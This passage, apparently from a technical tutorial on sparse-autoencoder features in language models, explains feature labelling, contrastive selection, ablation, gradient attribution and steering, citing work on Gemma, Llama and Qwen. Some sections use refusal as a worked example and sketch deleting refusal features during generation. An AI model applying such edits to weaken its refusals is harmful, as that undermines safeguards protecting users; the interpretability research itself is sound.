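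Ranking features by activation strength can return a feature that reasonably describes a whole passage, but it can also return one for a single word. For a passage about Magna Carta, the top result was a feature labelled "historical references", which was active on 14 tokens. When Neuronpedia ranked features by their strength on the title in a sentence about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*, the top result was a feature that is active on the word "Great".

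The site's test function can check a guess about a feature on many examples. Lin found a feature in a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with Z, and tested it on 427 such words from a Scrabble list. It was active on all of them, so there was no sign of absorption. To show that the feature is specific to Z, the test would also need words that start with other letters, since a feature active on every word would pass too.

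### How language models label features

No one can read the top texts for a million features, so language models write most of the labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

A feature's label depends a lot on what the labelling model receives besides the texts that activate the feature strongly. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, compared two labelling prompts on transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. The older prompt focused on the tokens where the feature was strongest. The newer one also lists the tokens immediately after those and the output tokens that the feature promotes most. For one feature, the older prompt produced a description mixing locations, political words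 and code, while the newer one produced "cities". For another feature, which was active just before the number 8, the older prompt produced "citation numbers" and the newer one produced "say 8".

The newer prompt includes only 24 tokens around the point of highest activation, according to Neuronpedia. Lin accepted that it might therefore miss patterns that span longer texts, but had not yet found an example. This seems a real concern for someone studying a behaviour, since it can take a whole paragraph to see that a model is flattering the user or drifting off the subject.

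Labels can also be too general. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a model trained only on Python code. The usual prompts gave labels like "snippets of code", but a prompt written for Python gave "for loop and its iterable". They also had to change the sample texts, because ordinary Python files contain words the model had never seen, and these produced nonsensical top examples.

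Researchers test a feature's label by checking whether it predicts where the feature is active, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2. A model wrote the label after seeing texts that activated the feature and texts that didn't. A model given the label then had to pick out the activating texts from a shuffled list of both kinds. If half the texts on the list activate the feature, a model using a useless label will get about half the answers right.

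This test is the basis for the earlier remark that very frequent features are slightly harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues show the result for SAEs on the residual stream of the Gemma 3 1B base model, at four layers. The SAE's width and L0 did not significantly affect the scores.

The score depends on which inactive texts are on the list. Suppose a feature is active only on Chinese news reports and has the label "Chinese text". The label gets a perfect score if all the inactive texts are in English, but a lower one if some are Chinese poems, because the model will wrongly pick those too. A random sample of mostly English text would contain few Chinese poems, so anyone who relies on a label should add some inactive texts that resemble the active ones by hand.

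Even a perfect score for a feature's label doesn't show what the feature does to the output. The encoder determines when a feature is active, while its effect depends on its decoder direction and the later layers. Replacing the decoder direction with a random vector would leave the label's score unchanged, because the feature would still be active on exactly the same texts, but steering with the feature would have a completely different effect. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a more basic problem. A random transformer has learned no behaviour, so if its features can score as well as those of a trained model, a good score can't show that a feature corresponds to anything the model has learned.

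### Comparing two sets of prompts

The features that are strongest on one prompt reflect everything about it, including its subject, grammar and punctuation. To narrow them down to a behaviour, researchers collect prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. They then rank each feature i by the difference in its average strength:

Δ(i) = mean of f(i) on positive prompts − mean of f(i) on negative prompts

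As an example of contrastive selection, suppose a chat model refuses "How do I pick a lock?" but answers "How do I pick a melon?", and a researcher has four such pairs of prompts. The table gives made-up strengths for three features.

| Feature | Refused prompts | Answered prompts | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 7, 6 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| B | 20, 22, 19, 21 | 19, 20, 21, 20 | 20.5 − 20 = 0.5 |
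| C | 0, 0, 0, 24 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

B is the strongest feature on most of the refused prompts, but it is just as strong on the answered ones, so it does not distinguish them. C ranks first by difference in strength, although it is active on only one refused prompt and probably reflects something peculiar to that prompt. A is the best candidate. It is active on all four refused prompts and one answered prompt, a difference of 75 percentage points, against 25 for C, so it would rank first if the researcher compared how often each feature is active instead of how strongly. Using both measures takes no extra data.

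The choice of tokens to average over also matters. For a refusal, the last token of the prompt is a natural option because the model is about to start its answer there. For a property of the whole text, such as its language, averaging over all tokens makes more sense.

### Reading the output side

The texts that activate a feature show only its input side. For a first look at the output side, researchers project the feature's decoder direction d onto the vocabulary. The model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token. Multiplying d by the same matrix,

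s = W_U d,

gives the amount that one unit of the feature would add to each token's score if its contribution went straight to the output (ignoring the rescaling before the last step). For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and the row for "melon" is (1, 1), the feature adds 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the score of "melon" per unit of strength.

One feature page on Neuronpedia lists " endpoint" first, with a score of 0.90, followed by tokens such as " Gateway" (0.86), " API" (0.84) and " Documentation" (0.84). The feature appears to be for writing about software interfaces. The list also contains the fragments "KEN" and "BILITIES", and the lowest-scoring tokens, which include "ning", "fur" and " Gaia", have nothing obvious in common. It is normal for only part of the list to make sense.

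The projection ignores everything that later layers do with the feature, so it works best near the end of the model. Deng and colleagues say that when researchers project whole activations the same way, the results often have significant errors except in the last few layers. The projection can also fail quite late in the model. Lin notes that the top output tokens for the "say 8" feature, at layer 20, had nothing to do with the number 8. A list of unrelated tokens is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect on the output. If the list is clear, the feature is worth testing by editing it.

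### A worked case: features for ten languages

Deng and colleagues (ACL 2025) used this kind of contrast to find language features, including the Chinese one described earlier. They compared English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic in the models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the texts from Flores-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages, and the features from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope residual-stream SAEs.

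The measure already described, which they call monolinguality, is

ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − γ(s, L),

where μ is the average strength of feature s on language L, and γ is the mean of its averages on the other nine. They calculated this for every feature from 100 sentences per language and ranked the features. In most languages one feature stood well above the rest, and in some the second was also high. A feature picked at random scored close to zero.

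The measure can give a high score to a feature that responds to two similar languages. Suppose one feature averages 10 on Spanish, 9 on Portuguese and 0 on everything else. Its γ for Spanish is 9/9 = 1, so its ν is 9. A feature that averages 9 on Spanish and 0 elsewhere also has a ν of 9, although it is far more specific to Spanish. Subtracting the highest of the other averages, instead of their mean, would give 1 for the first feature and 9 for the second.

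Something like this seems to have happened with French and Spanish. At six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

When Deng and colleagues removed the top two features for each language, they used directional ablation, which replaces the activation x with

x′ = x − (d̂ · x) d̂,

where d̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. This takes out everything that lies along the direction, even on tokens where the SAE treats the feature as inactive, so it is a larger edit than setting the feature's strength to zero.

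The damage fell mainly on the target language, as already described, and this held in all three models. Deng and colleagues left English out of these comparisons because, as the main language of most models, it often behaves differently. The French results are the most detailed:

- French text suffered most. The extra damage from removing both features together, mentioned earlier, appeared at some layers.
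- Spanish text also suffered a good deal at some layers, which Deng and colleagues put down to the shared feature. Removing both features did about as much damage as the two separate removals added together.
- Japanese text was almost unaffected at every layer.

This is good evidence that the features matter for predicting text in a particular language. It is less direct evidence that they affect which language the model writes in, because the loss measures how well the model predicts text someone else wrote.

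In the mixed-language sentences described earlier, the Spanish words strengthened the Spanish feature on a French noun and weakened the French feature. Both changes were smaller for Korean nouns, perhaps because Korean is less like Spanish. A contrast built from isolated words may therefore not hold for whole sentences.

Other ways of selecting features also find language features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selects them by how likely they are to be active, and studies the MLPs instead of the residual stream. Most of the features it found were in the middle and late layers, and they could be used to identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a widely used tool. Wong and colleagues' random-token filter, described earlier, has the advantage of needing text in only one language.

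### Errors in the comparison, and how to catch them

A contrast finds whatever differs between the two sets of prompts, and the behaviour is rarely the only difference. Length is easy to overlook. For example, a feature that is active only on the start-of-text marker, with a strength of 100, averages 20 over the tokens of a 5-token prompt and 5 over those of a 20-token prompt. If the refused prompts are the short ones, Δ is 15, which would put this feature at the top of the table above. Leaving out the first token removes this problem. Matching the lengths of the prompts also deals with features that are active near the beginning or end of a text.

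Topic is harder to control for. Feature A in the table might represent crime rather than refusal, because all the refused prompts were about crime. To separate the two, one can add prompts about crime that the model answers, such as "What is the sentence for burglary?", and refused prompts about other topics. A refusal feature should activate on refused prompts whatever their topic, and not on the answered prompts about crime. For language features, translations separate language from topic in the same way.

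Rewording the prompts identifies features that respond to a particular phrase. For example, a feature that appears to represent reasoning may only respond to words like "therefore". If it disappears from the top of the ranking when the prompts are reworded, it was probably responding to the original wording.

With so many features, some can appear linked to refusal by chance, even when the prompts are well matched. With four refused and four answered prompts, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight count as refused, so a feature unrelated to refusal has at most a 1 in 70 chance of being stronger on every refused prompt than on any answered one. With 16,384 features per layer, that gives an average of up to 234 false candidates in one layer and nearly 4,700 across 20 layers. The actual numbers will be lower because most features are inactive on most prompts. With 20 prompts of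 each kind, the probability for each feature falls to less than 1 in 100 billion.

Two simple checks help rule out features that were selected by luck. One is to select features on half of the prompts and recalculate Δ on the other half, where a lucky feature's Δ will usually fall back towards zero. Deng and colleagues set aside 500 sentences per language for later experiments, none of which overlapped with the 100 they had used for selection. The other check is to shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" at random, repeat the whole search many times, and record the largest Δ each time. A real candidate's Δ should be clearly larger than these. Neither check rules out topic or length as the explanation, because a difference that runs through all the prompts will pass both.

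The choice of layer raises the same problem. Suppose the true effect is equal at 20 layers and each measurement has some independent random error. The largest of the 20 measurements will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. A researcher who tries every layer and reports only the best one will therefore exaggerate the effect, even if the feature is real. Deng and colleagues plotted the results of the language experiments across layers. The damage varied significantly from layer to layer, so a single layer could have been very misleading.

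Someone who needs a single layer can fix it in advance, or choose it on one set of prompts and report the result on another. The same applies to the dictionary, since a release like Gemma Scope has several for each layer. Deng and colleagues, for example, always used the SAE with the second-lowest L0.

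## Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour

Comparing prompts gives a researcher a shortlist of features that are active when the behaviour occurs. To test whether one of them contributes to the behaviour, the researcher changes only that feature's strength while the model runs and compares the output with that of an unedited run.

### The four standard edits

Suppose a feature has strength f on some token and decoder direction d. Changing its strength to a new value v means replacing the activation x with

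x′ = x + (v − f) d.

The standard edits differ only in the choice of v:

| Edit | New strength v | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −f d |
| Mean ablation | r, the average strength on a reference set of prompts | (r − f) d |
| Clamping | c, a fixed value that the researcher chooses | (c − f) d |
| Patching | f*, the strength on a different prompt | (f* − f) d |

Steering, by contrast, adds the same multiple of d whatever the feature's strength was.

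Zero ablation is the simplest edit, but it can be drastic. In the refusal example, feature B had a strength of about 20 on every prompt, so setting it to zero puts the model in a state that none of these prompts produces. The output may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average, 20.25, which removes only the differences between prompts. But if a feature is rare, mean ablation adds a little of it to every prompt where it was absent.

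Patching works well with matched pairs of prompts. In the third pair of that example, feature A had a strength of 7 on the refused prompt and 4 on the answered one. Setting it to 4 on the refused prompt tests whether the model refuses because of that difference.

### Why the reconstruction error goes back in

The earlier toy example had an activation x = (3.0, 4.1) and a feature C with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5.08. Suppose the output of interest is the log-probability of some answer, and its gradient at x is (0.1, −0.05). This means that a small increase in the first number raises the output by 0.1 per unit, and a small increase in the second lowers it by 0.05 per unit. Along C's direction the slope is

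0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.02,

so removing 5.08 units of C should change the output by −5.08 × 0.02, or about −0.10.

Passing on an edited reconstruction would also lose the reconstruction error, here (−0.048, 0.036). That loss would change the output by +0.0066, making the total change −0.095. The discrepancy is small because C is so strong. For a feature with the same slope and a strength of 0.3, the ablation should change the output by −0.006, but losing the error as well would make the output rise by 0.0006, so the measured effect would have the wrong sign.

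Guo and colleagues therefore keep the reconstruction error in every edit. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes another solution, comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one so that both runs lack the error. This also isolates the feature, but in a model already running on slightly wrong activations.

### Why activation data cannot settle the effect

The prediction of −0.10 required the gradient, which requires access to the model. Most searches for features use only activations and outputs on ordinary prompts. Suppose the two numbers in the activation are equal on every prompt. A model that outputs the first number and a model that outputs the second would then produce identical data. If a researcher adds 1 to the first number alone, the output rises by 1 in the first model and stays the same in the second. No correlation, difference in averages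 or significance test on the original data could distinguish the two models.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F be the function from activations to the output, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between two observed activations. Take any observed activation x₁ and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁).

The extra term is zero on all the observed activations, so F and F_ζ fit the data equally well. But if an edit averages ū over prompts, its effect under F_ζ differs from its effect under F by ū · ζ. If ū lies even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, some choice of ζ will give the effect under F_ζ any size and sign.

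The proof shows that nothing in the activation data rules out badly wrong predictions. It doesn't show that predictions from the data will be badly wrong in practice, because a trained network is not an arbitrary function. In the experiments, the observed activations covered very few directions. The analysis grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts per group, and the activations from 11 prompts can differ along at most 10 directions. Nearly all of the typical steering edit's length lay outside those directions. Larger groups would cover more directions.

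### Intervention attribution and the gap

For anyone with the model's weights, the gradient supplies the missing information. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution of an edit Δ as

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F,

where ∇F is the gradient at that prompt's activation. In the toy example, with its single prompt, α is −0.10. One backward pass, the same calculation that computes gradients during training, gives ∇F for a prompt, and the researcher can then estimate the effect of any number of edits to it. Interpretability researchers already used this shortcut under the name attribution patching.

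They compared it with a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's score at the last token. Multiplying the regression slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score gives a predicted effect, ρ. The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

To write the terms out, let γ be the average gradient and b the regression slope of the output on the whole activation. Let v be the change in the whole activation that, across prompts, goes with the edit's change in the score. Then

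s = v · (b − γ)

c = (v − ū) · γ

e = average of (Δ − ū) · (∇F − γ).

Each term corresponds to a different mistake, and each of Guo and colleagues' small examples isolates one of them:

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, the Stein residual | The output curves, so the slope between prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt | x is −1 or 1, F = x³, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
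| c, the omitted-variable term | Something else varies with the feature across prompts, but the edit leaves it alone | x₁ always equals x₂, F = x₂, and the edit adds 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| e, the edit–gradient covariance | The edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive, or less | x is 0 or 2, F = x²/4, and the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The last example also shows a weakness of the gradient. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and does nothing on the other, an average change of −0.5. The probe predicts this change correctly but the gradient doesn't, because the slope at x = 2 does not hold all the way down to 0. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether gradients predict the effects of full ablations in real models.

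### How well the predictions did

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, copying patterns from the prompt and simple arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. In each test, they set one feature to zero at every token except the first and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. The errors below are in standard deviations of that log-probability within a task.

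| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe covers only the last token. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. This lowers the probe's scores, which are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all the tokens, which nearly eliminates the problem. The signs from these probes disagreed with the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and probe. On the two Gemma models, the disagreement was about what guessing would give, so these probes still do badly there, though not as badly as the table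 suggests.

The gradient predicts the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. Multiplying the gradient by the edit separately for each prompt also matters, because multiplying the feature's average strength by the average gradient leaves out the term e, which for GPT-2 was larger than the part that remains in about half of cases.

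The earlier "Turkish" example comes from Gemma 2 9B, with features ranked by a statistical importance score called FDFI. Deleting the 23rd-ranked feature affected the answer much more than deleting the first, even though deleting the first changed the activations four times as much. The gradient closely predicted the effects of both deletions. Deleting the 23rd feature made "Turkish" more likely, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer.

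Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results. They required a task on which features selected by attribution had a larger effect than those selected by FDFI, and only one qualified. On two other prompts from the same task, deleting the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007, compared with about 0.05 for "Turkish". The example shows how the two rankings can differ, but evidence that they usually do has to come from the full set of tasks.

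For that comparison, they selected up to ten features per task by several methods and deleted them together on held-out prompts. The features selected by attribution had a larger average effect than those selected by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their effect was larger in 24 combinations than that of features selected by a difference in average strength, much like the Δ of the refusal example. It was larger than that of features selected by FDFI in 23, but the confidence interval for the average advantage over FDFI included zero. A larger effect is not necessarily more useful, since deleting the features may make the right answer more or less likely.

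Each of these outputs is the probability of one known answer. To apply the method to refusals, a researcher could take the gradient of the log-probability of a typical opening, such as "I'm sorry, but", and use it to rank the shortlist. They could then delete the top features during generation and count the refusals. Counting refusals is still necessary because the gradient covers only the chosen opening.

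### Testing features for single words

A feature's expected effect is easier to specify when the feature represents one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such features in seven combinations of model and SAE: Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B with two kinds of SAE each, and Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 with one each. They picked features whose decoder direction closely matched the embedding of one token. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in the model's score for that token. As a control, they did the same with a random feature from the same SAE whose average strength was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

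The single-token features lowered the score significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The exceptions were mostly in Gemma 3 1B, where only 9 of 26 layers showed this effect with the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Many of the effects were small. For features that represent ordinary nouns, which made up over half the total, the score fell by 0.063 on average, reducing the odds of the word by about 6 per cent. For features that represent numbers, the average fall was 0.522, reducing the odds by about 40 per cent. "Necessary" is therefore a strong word for this result, since the model could usually still produce the token. The measure is also a little odd, because a model's scores at any position are for the next token. For a feature that is active on the word "dog", the test measures how likely the model is to write "dog" again immediately afterwards.

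In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's final score 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, but early deletions disrupted the layers that followed more. An early feature may therefore matter a good deal to the computation while having little effect on the token a researcher measures.

### One feature, many effects

An average over prompts can also hide differences in what a feature does on each prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests for this by deleting the same feature on up to 64 prompts. Each deletion gives a vector of changes to the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors measures how consistent the effects are. If three deletions all push the scores in the direction (1, 0), the average is 1. If the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1,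 0), the three similarities are 0, −1 and 0, and the average is −1/3.

The experiments used three kinds of SAE, each with 65K features, applied after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group of features came from tasks like copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Each feature was active on at least 90 per cent of its task's examples. The other group came from a method for finding features that control which country the model associates with a city.

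*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that only 3 of the 239 features in the copying and rule group had effects in one consistent direction. Most had no pattern that the method could identify. Among the city–country features with enough data, 25 of 10,632 had effects in one consistent direction, but between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few directions.

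Yet the copying and rule features matter to these tasks. In one task, the model learns from the prompt that certain pairs of words go with a certain label. Deleting nine features at the last token, while keeping the reconstruction error, cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Deleting nine random features with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Targeted deletion reduced accuracy more than random deletion in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in the weakest case accuracy was 95.7 per cent after targeted deletion and 98.3 per cent after random deletion.

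These results are consistent with each other if the features help with an operation rather than a particular word. A feature that helps the model copy has to raise the score of "apple" on one prompt and the score of "car" on another, so a researcher who measured only the score of "apple" across all the prompts would find almost no effect.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

One can use the model's weights to work out which outputs to measure, instead of trying many prompts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each feature's decoder direction with the output vocabulary, as described earlier. They also compared its encoder row with the input embeddings to find which tokens tend to activate it, and looked at how the next layer's attention would use it.

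An attention head decides how much one position draws on another by comparing a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second. Multiplying feature i's decoder direction by the head's query weights gives its contribution to the query, qᵢ, and multiplying feature j's by the key weights gives kⱼ. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √n,

where n is the length of these vectors, estimates how strongly a position with feature i attends to a position with feature j. A feature can have a large role here without promoting any recognisable token.

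In the Gemma models, about a quarter of features had a clear list of output tokens, where the tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and the scores were concentrated on a few of them. In Llama, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. The early Llama features tended to match input tokens instead.

Liu and Deng checked the output lists by zero ablation, with about 100 features at each of 16 layers in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. For each feature, they used the prompt on which it is strongest and measured how much ablation changed the score of its top output token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features without a clear list. Some difference was inevitable because the controls had no particular connection to that token. But ablating the features with clear lists also changed the model's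 predictions over the whole vocabulary far more than ablating the controls did.

A more serious problem is that the edits may have differed in size. The controls were active on the same token and had decoder directions of almost the same length, but zero ablation makes a larger edit when a feature is more strongly active. The tested feature was at its peak, while the control only had to be active. Part of the difference in effect may therefore come from a larger edit rather than from the role predicted from the weights. The same applies to the attention tests, where deleting features with a predicted role in queries changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as deleting controls, taking the median in each test.

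### When an ablation changes nothing

If deleting a feature has no effect, the feature may not matter to the behaviour. Several other explanations are possible, and different experiments can test for them.

Deleting a feature can have no effect on the output if another feature is redundant with it. Suppose two features have strengths a = 1 and b = 1, and the output is the smaller of 1 and a + b. Deleting either feature leaves the output at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. The gradient is also zero, because small changes to a or b don't change the output. Deleting related features together avoids this problem. Cho and colleagues also measured redundancy within a layer. After each deletion, they projected the edited activation directly onto the vocabulary and checked whether the token's rank had stayed within twice its old value. The rank stayed within that limit for 96 to 98 per cent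 of features in the two models with Llama Scope SAEs, and for 62 to 71 per cent in Gemma 2. Both the models and the SAEs differ, so this comparison can't show which of them accounts for the gap.

**Compensation by later layers.** Suppose a feature adds 2 to a token's score, and a later attention head adds nothing while the feature is present but 2 when it is absent. Deleting the feature then leaves the score unchanged. To detect this, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all later attention and MLP components at their values from the unedited run. In this example, the score will then fall by 2. If the score doesn't fall, the feature may still affect it in a normal run, because holding these outputs fixed also blocks any effect the feature has through later components. Cho and colleagues' measure of redundancy cannot detect compensation, since it uses the activation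 before any later layer has run.

Ablation can miss a feature's effect if it is applied at the wrong position. A feature may affect the answer through its activation on a country's name early in the prompt, but be inactive on the last token, where the model gives its answer. Zero ablation at the last token then changes nothing. This is common. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that for about a third of the selected features, deletion had an appreciable predicted effect on the answer while the last-token probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were never active on the last token. Deleting a feature at every position except the start-of-text marker is therefore a sensible first test. Deleting it at one position at a time can then show where it matters.

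Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. If a deletion raises the output by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average change is zero. Reporting the average absolute change as well reveals these effects.

### Controls for a positive result

If an ablation changes the behaviour, the first check is whether any edit of that size would have done the same. The usual control is to delete random features, which must match the tested feature in f‖d‖ (its strength times the length of its decoder direction) on the same tokens. Deleting a random feature of strength 2 is not a fair control for deleting one of strength 40. The control also needs more than one random feature, because a single one might happen to affect the behaviour. The word-label experiment used 20 random sets, and their accuracies had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a targeted set that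 left the accuracy at 90 per cent would have been unremarkable.

Testing on held-out prompts corrects for luck in selecting features by their effect, as it does when researchers select them by Δ. Random controls correct for it only if they go through the same selection, so a researcher who reports the largest effect among 100 features should compare it with the largest effect among 100 random ones.

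A dose curve plots the output against the size of the edit. In the toy example, removing a quarter of feature C should change the output by about −0.025, removing half by −0.05 and removing all of it by −0.10. In a real model, a roughly straight curve supports the claim that the feature contributes in proportion to its strength. If the output changes only when the feature is pushed far above any strength it reaches naturally, the edit may be breaking the model rather than revealing what the feature does.

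In Guo and colleagues' steering experiments, the gradient's linear prediction was almost exact for steps of a quarter of a standard deviation in the feature's score. For steps as large as the feature's highest observed strength, it nearly always had the right sign. At five times that strength, the actual response per unit differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Attribution also ranked features less accurately at larger steps. With steps of one standard deviation, it identified the feature with the largest response per unit in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 at the highest observed strength and in 5 at five times that strength, compared with about 3 expected from picking at random.

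## Steering whole responses with features

The tests above mostly measured how an edit changes the next token. Steering keeps an edit in place while the model writes, in order to change a whole response: its language, its subject, or whether it is a refusal. The model's weights stay as they are, so the user can turn the edit off again. *Qwen-Scope* gives the usual rule,

h′ = h + α d,

where h is the activation, d is the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. (This α has nothing to do with the attribution score of the previous section.)

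### What the rule leaves open

Applying the rule requires choosing a layer, the token positions to edit, the conditions for editing and a value for α. Published experiments differ on all four, so "steering with SAE features" may refer to quite different procedures in different papers.

The methods differ in which token positions they edit. *Steering LLMs?* edits every token, including the marker at the start of the text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) edits only the last token of each text. The refusal method at the end of this section amplifies its refusal features in only the first eight tokens of the response, where a refusal usually begins.

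The edit can also depend on the feature's current strength. *Steering LLMs?* clamps the feature, which sets its strength to a fixed value at every token. If that value is 10, clamping raises the strength by 6 at a token where it was 4 and lowers it by 5 at a token where it was 15. Duan adds a constant amount instead to avoid this change of sign. A stricter condition is to steer only when the prompt meets some test, which leaves most prompts unchanged.

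Some experiments also discard the reconstruction error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* passes on only the edited reconstruction, whereas *Steering LLMs?* adds the error back.

### Why too much steering damages fluency

Suppose the activation at every position is h = (10, 0), and a feature for "hair" has direction d = (0, 1). Transformers rescale the final vector before turning it into scores, so suppose the last step rescales h′ to length 5. The vocabulary has three words: one that fits the context, with output row (1, 0); "hair", with row (0, 1); and one that doesn't fit, with row (0, 0).

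The length of h′ is √(100 + α²). The fitting word therefore scores 50/√(100 + α²), "hair" scores 5α/√(100 + α²), and the unfitting word always scores 0.

| α | Score of fitting word | Score of "hair" | Probability of "hair" | Odds of fitting over unfitting word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 10% | 88 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 49% | 34 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 97% | 2.7 to 1 |

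With α = 5, "hair" appears about twice in 20 words, so the text can still be readable. With α = 50, it takes up 19 of the 20, because the push is the same at every position, including those where the grammar needs "in" or "the". Rescaling causes a separate problem, shown in the last column. It shrinks whatever the context contributed, so the model gets worse at telling fitting words from unfitting ones, and banning the word "hair" would not repair the text.

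*SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes a real case much like this, using a hair feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model. Given the opening "She saw a", the model continued with a woman in the distance, and weak steering didn't change that. At moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it wrote "hair" repeatedly.

Only the ratio of α to the length of h matters in this example. If h had length 100, α = 50 would do what α = 5 does in the table. The value of α is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and researchers usually set it relative to some observed activation. The choice of activation varies, so a factor of 2 is a different edit in each of the following papers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a steering factor by the feature's highest recorded strength. For Gemma 3 12B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning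 Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses twice the highest strength found in a collection of reasoning texts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* multiplies its factor by the strength of whichever feature is strongest on the prompt.

### Two cases from Qwen-Scope

In the first case, described earlier, the Qwen Team suppressed feature 6159, and a response that had mixed in Chinese came out entirely in English. In the second, the team had a Qwen3 model continue a story written in modern Chinese and activated feature 36398, which they associate with classical Chinese. The continuation took on a classical literary style but, according to *Qwen-Scope*, still followed the direction of the story.

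Each case is a single example, with no success rate. This matters more for the first case, because language mixing varies between responses when a model samples its words at random. If a prompt produces some Chinese in 30 per cent of responses, the unedited model would still respond wholly in English 70 per cent of the time, so one English response after the edit is very weak evidence. Twenty English responses out of twenty would be strong evidence, because the unedited model would produce that result in fewer than one in a thousand sets of twenty.

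The classical Chinese case is more convincing evidence of an effect, because a model rarely drifts into a classical style in the middle of a modern story. But it doesn't show how often the edit works, whether it works on other stories, whether the prose is any good, or whether steering has any advantage over simply asking the model for classical Chinese.

### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

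Wu and colleagues built AxBench to make that last comparison on a large scale. They chose two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while working the concept into the answer.

A language model judges each response on three questions, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each:

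- Does the response include the concept?
- Does it follow the instruction?
- Is it fluent?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any question makes the overall score zero, so a response that only repeats "hair" scores zero, however well it covers the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions for each concept. They used half the instructions to pick the best factor and the other half to score it.

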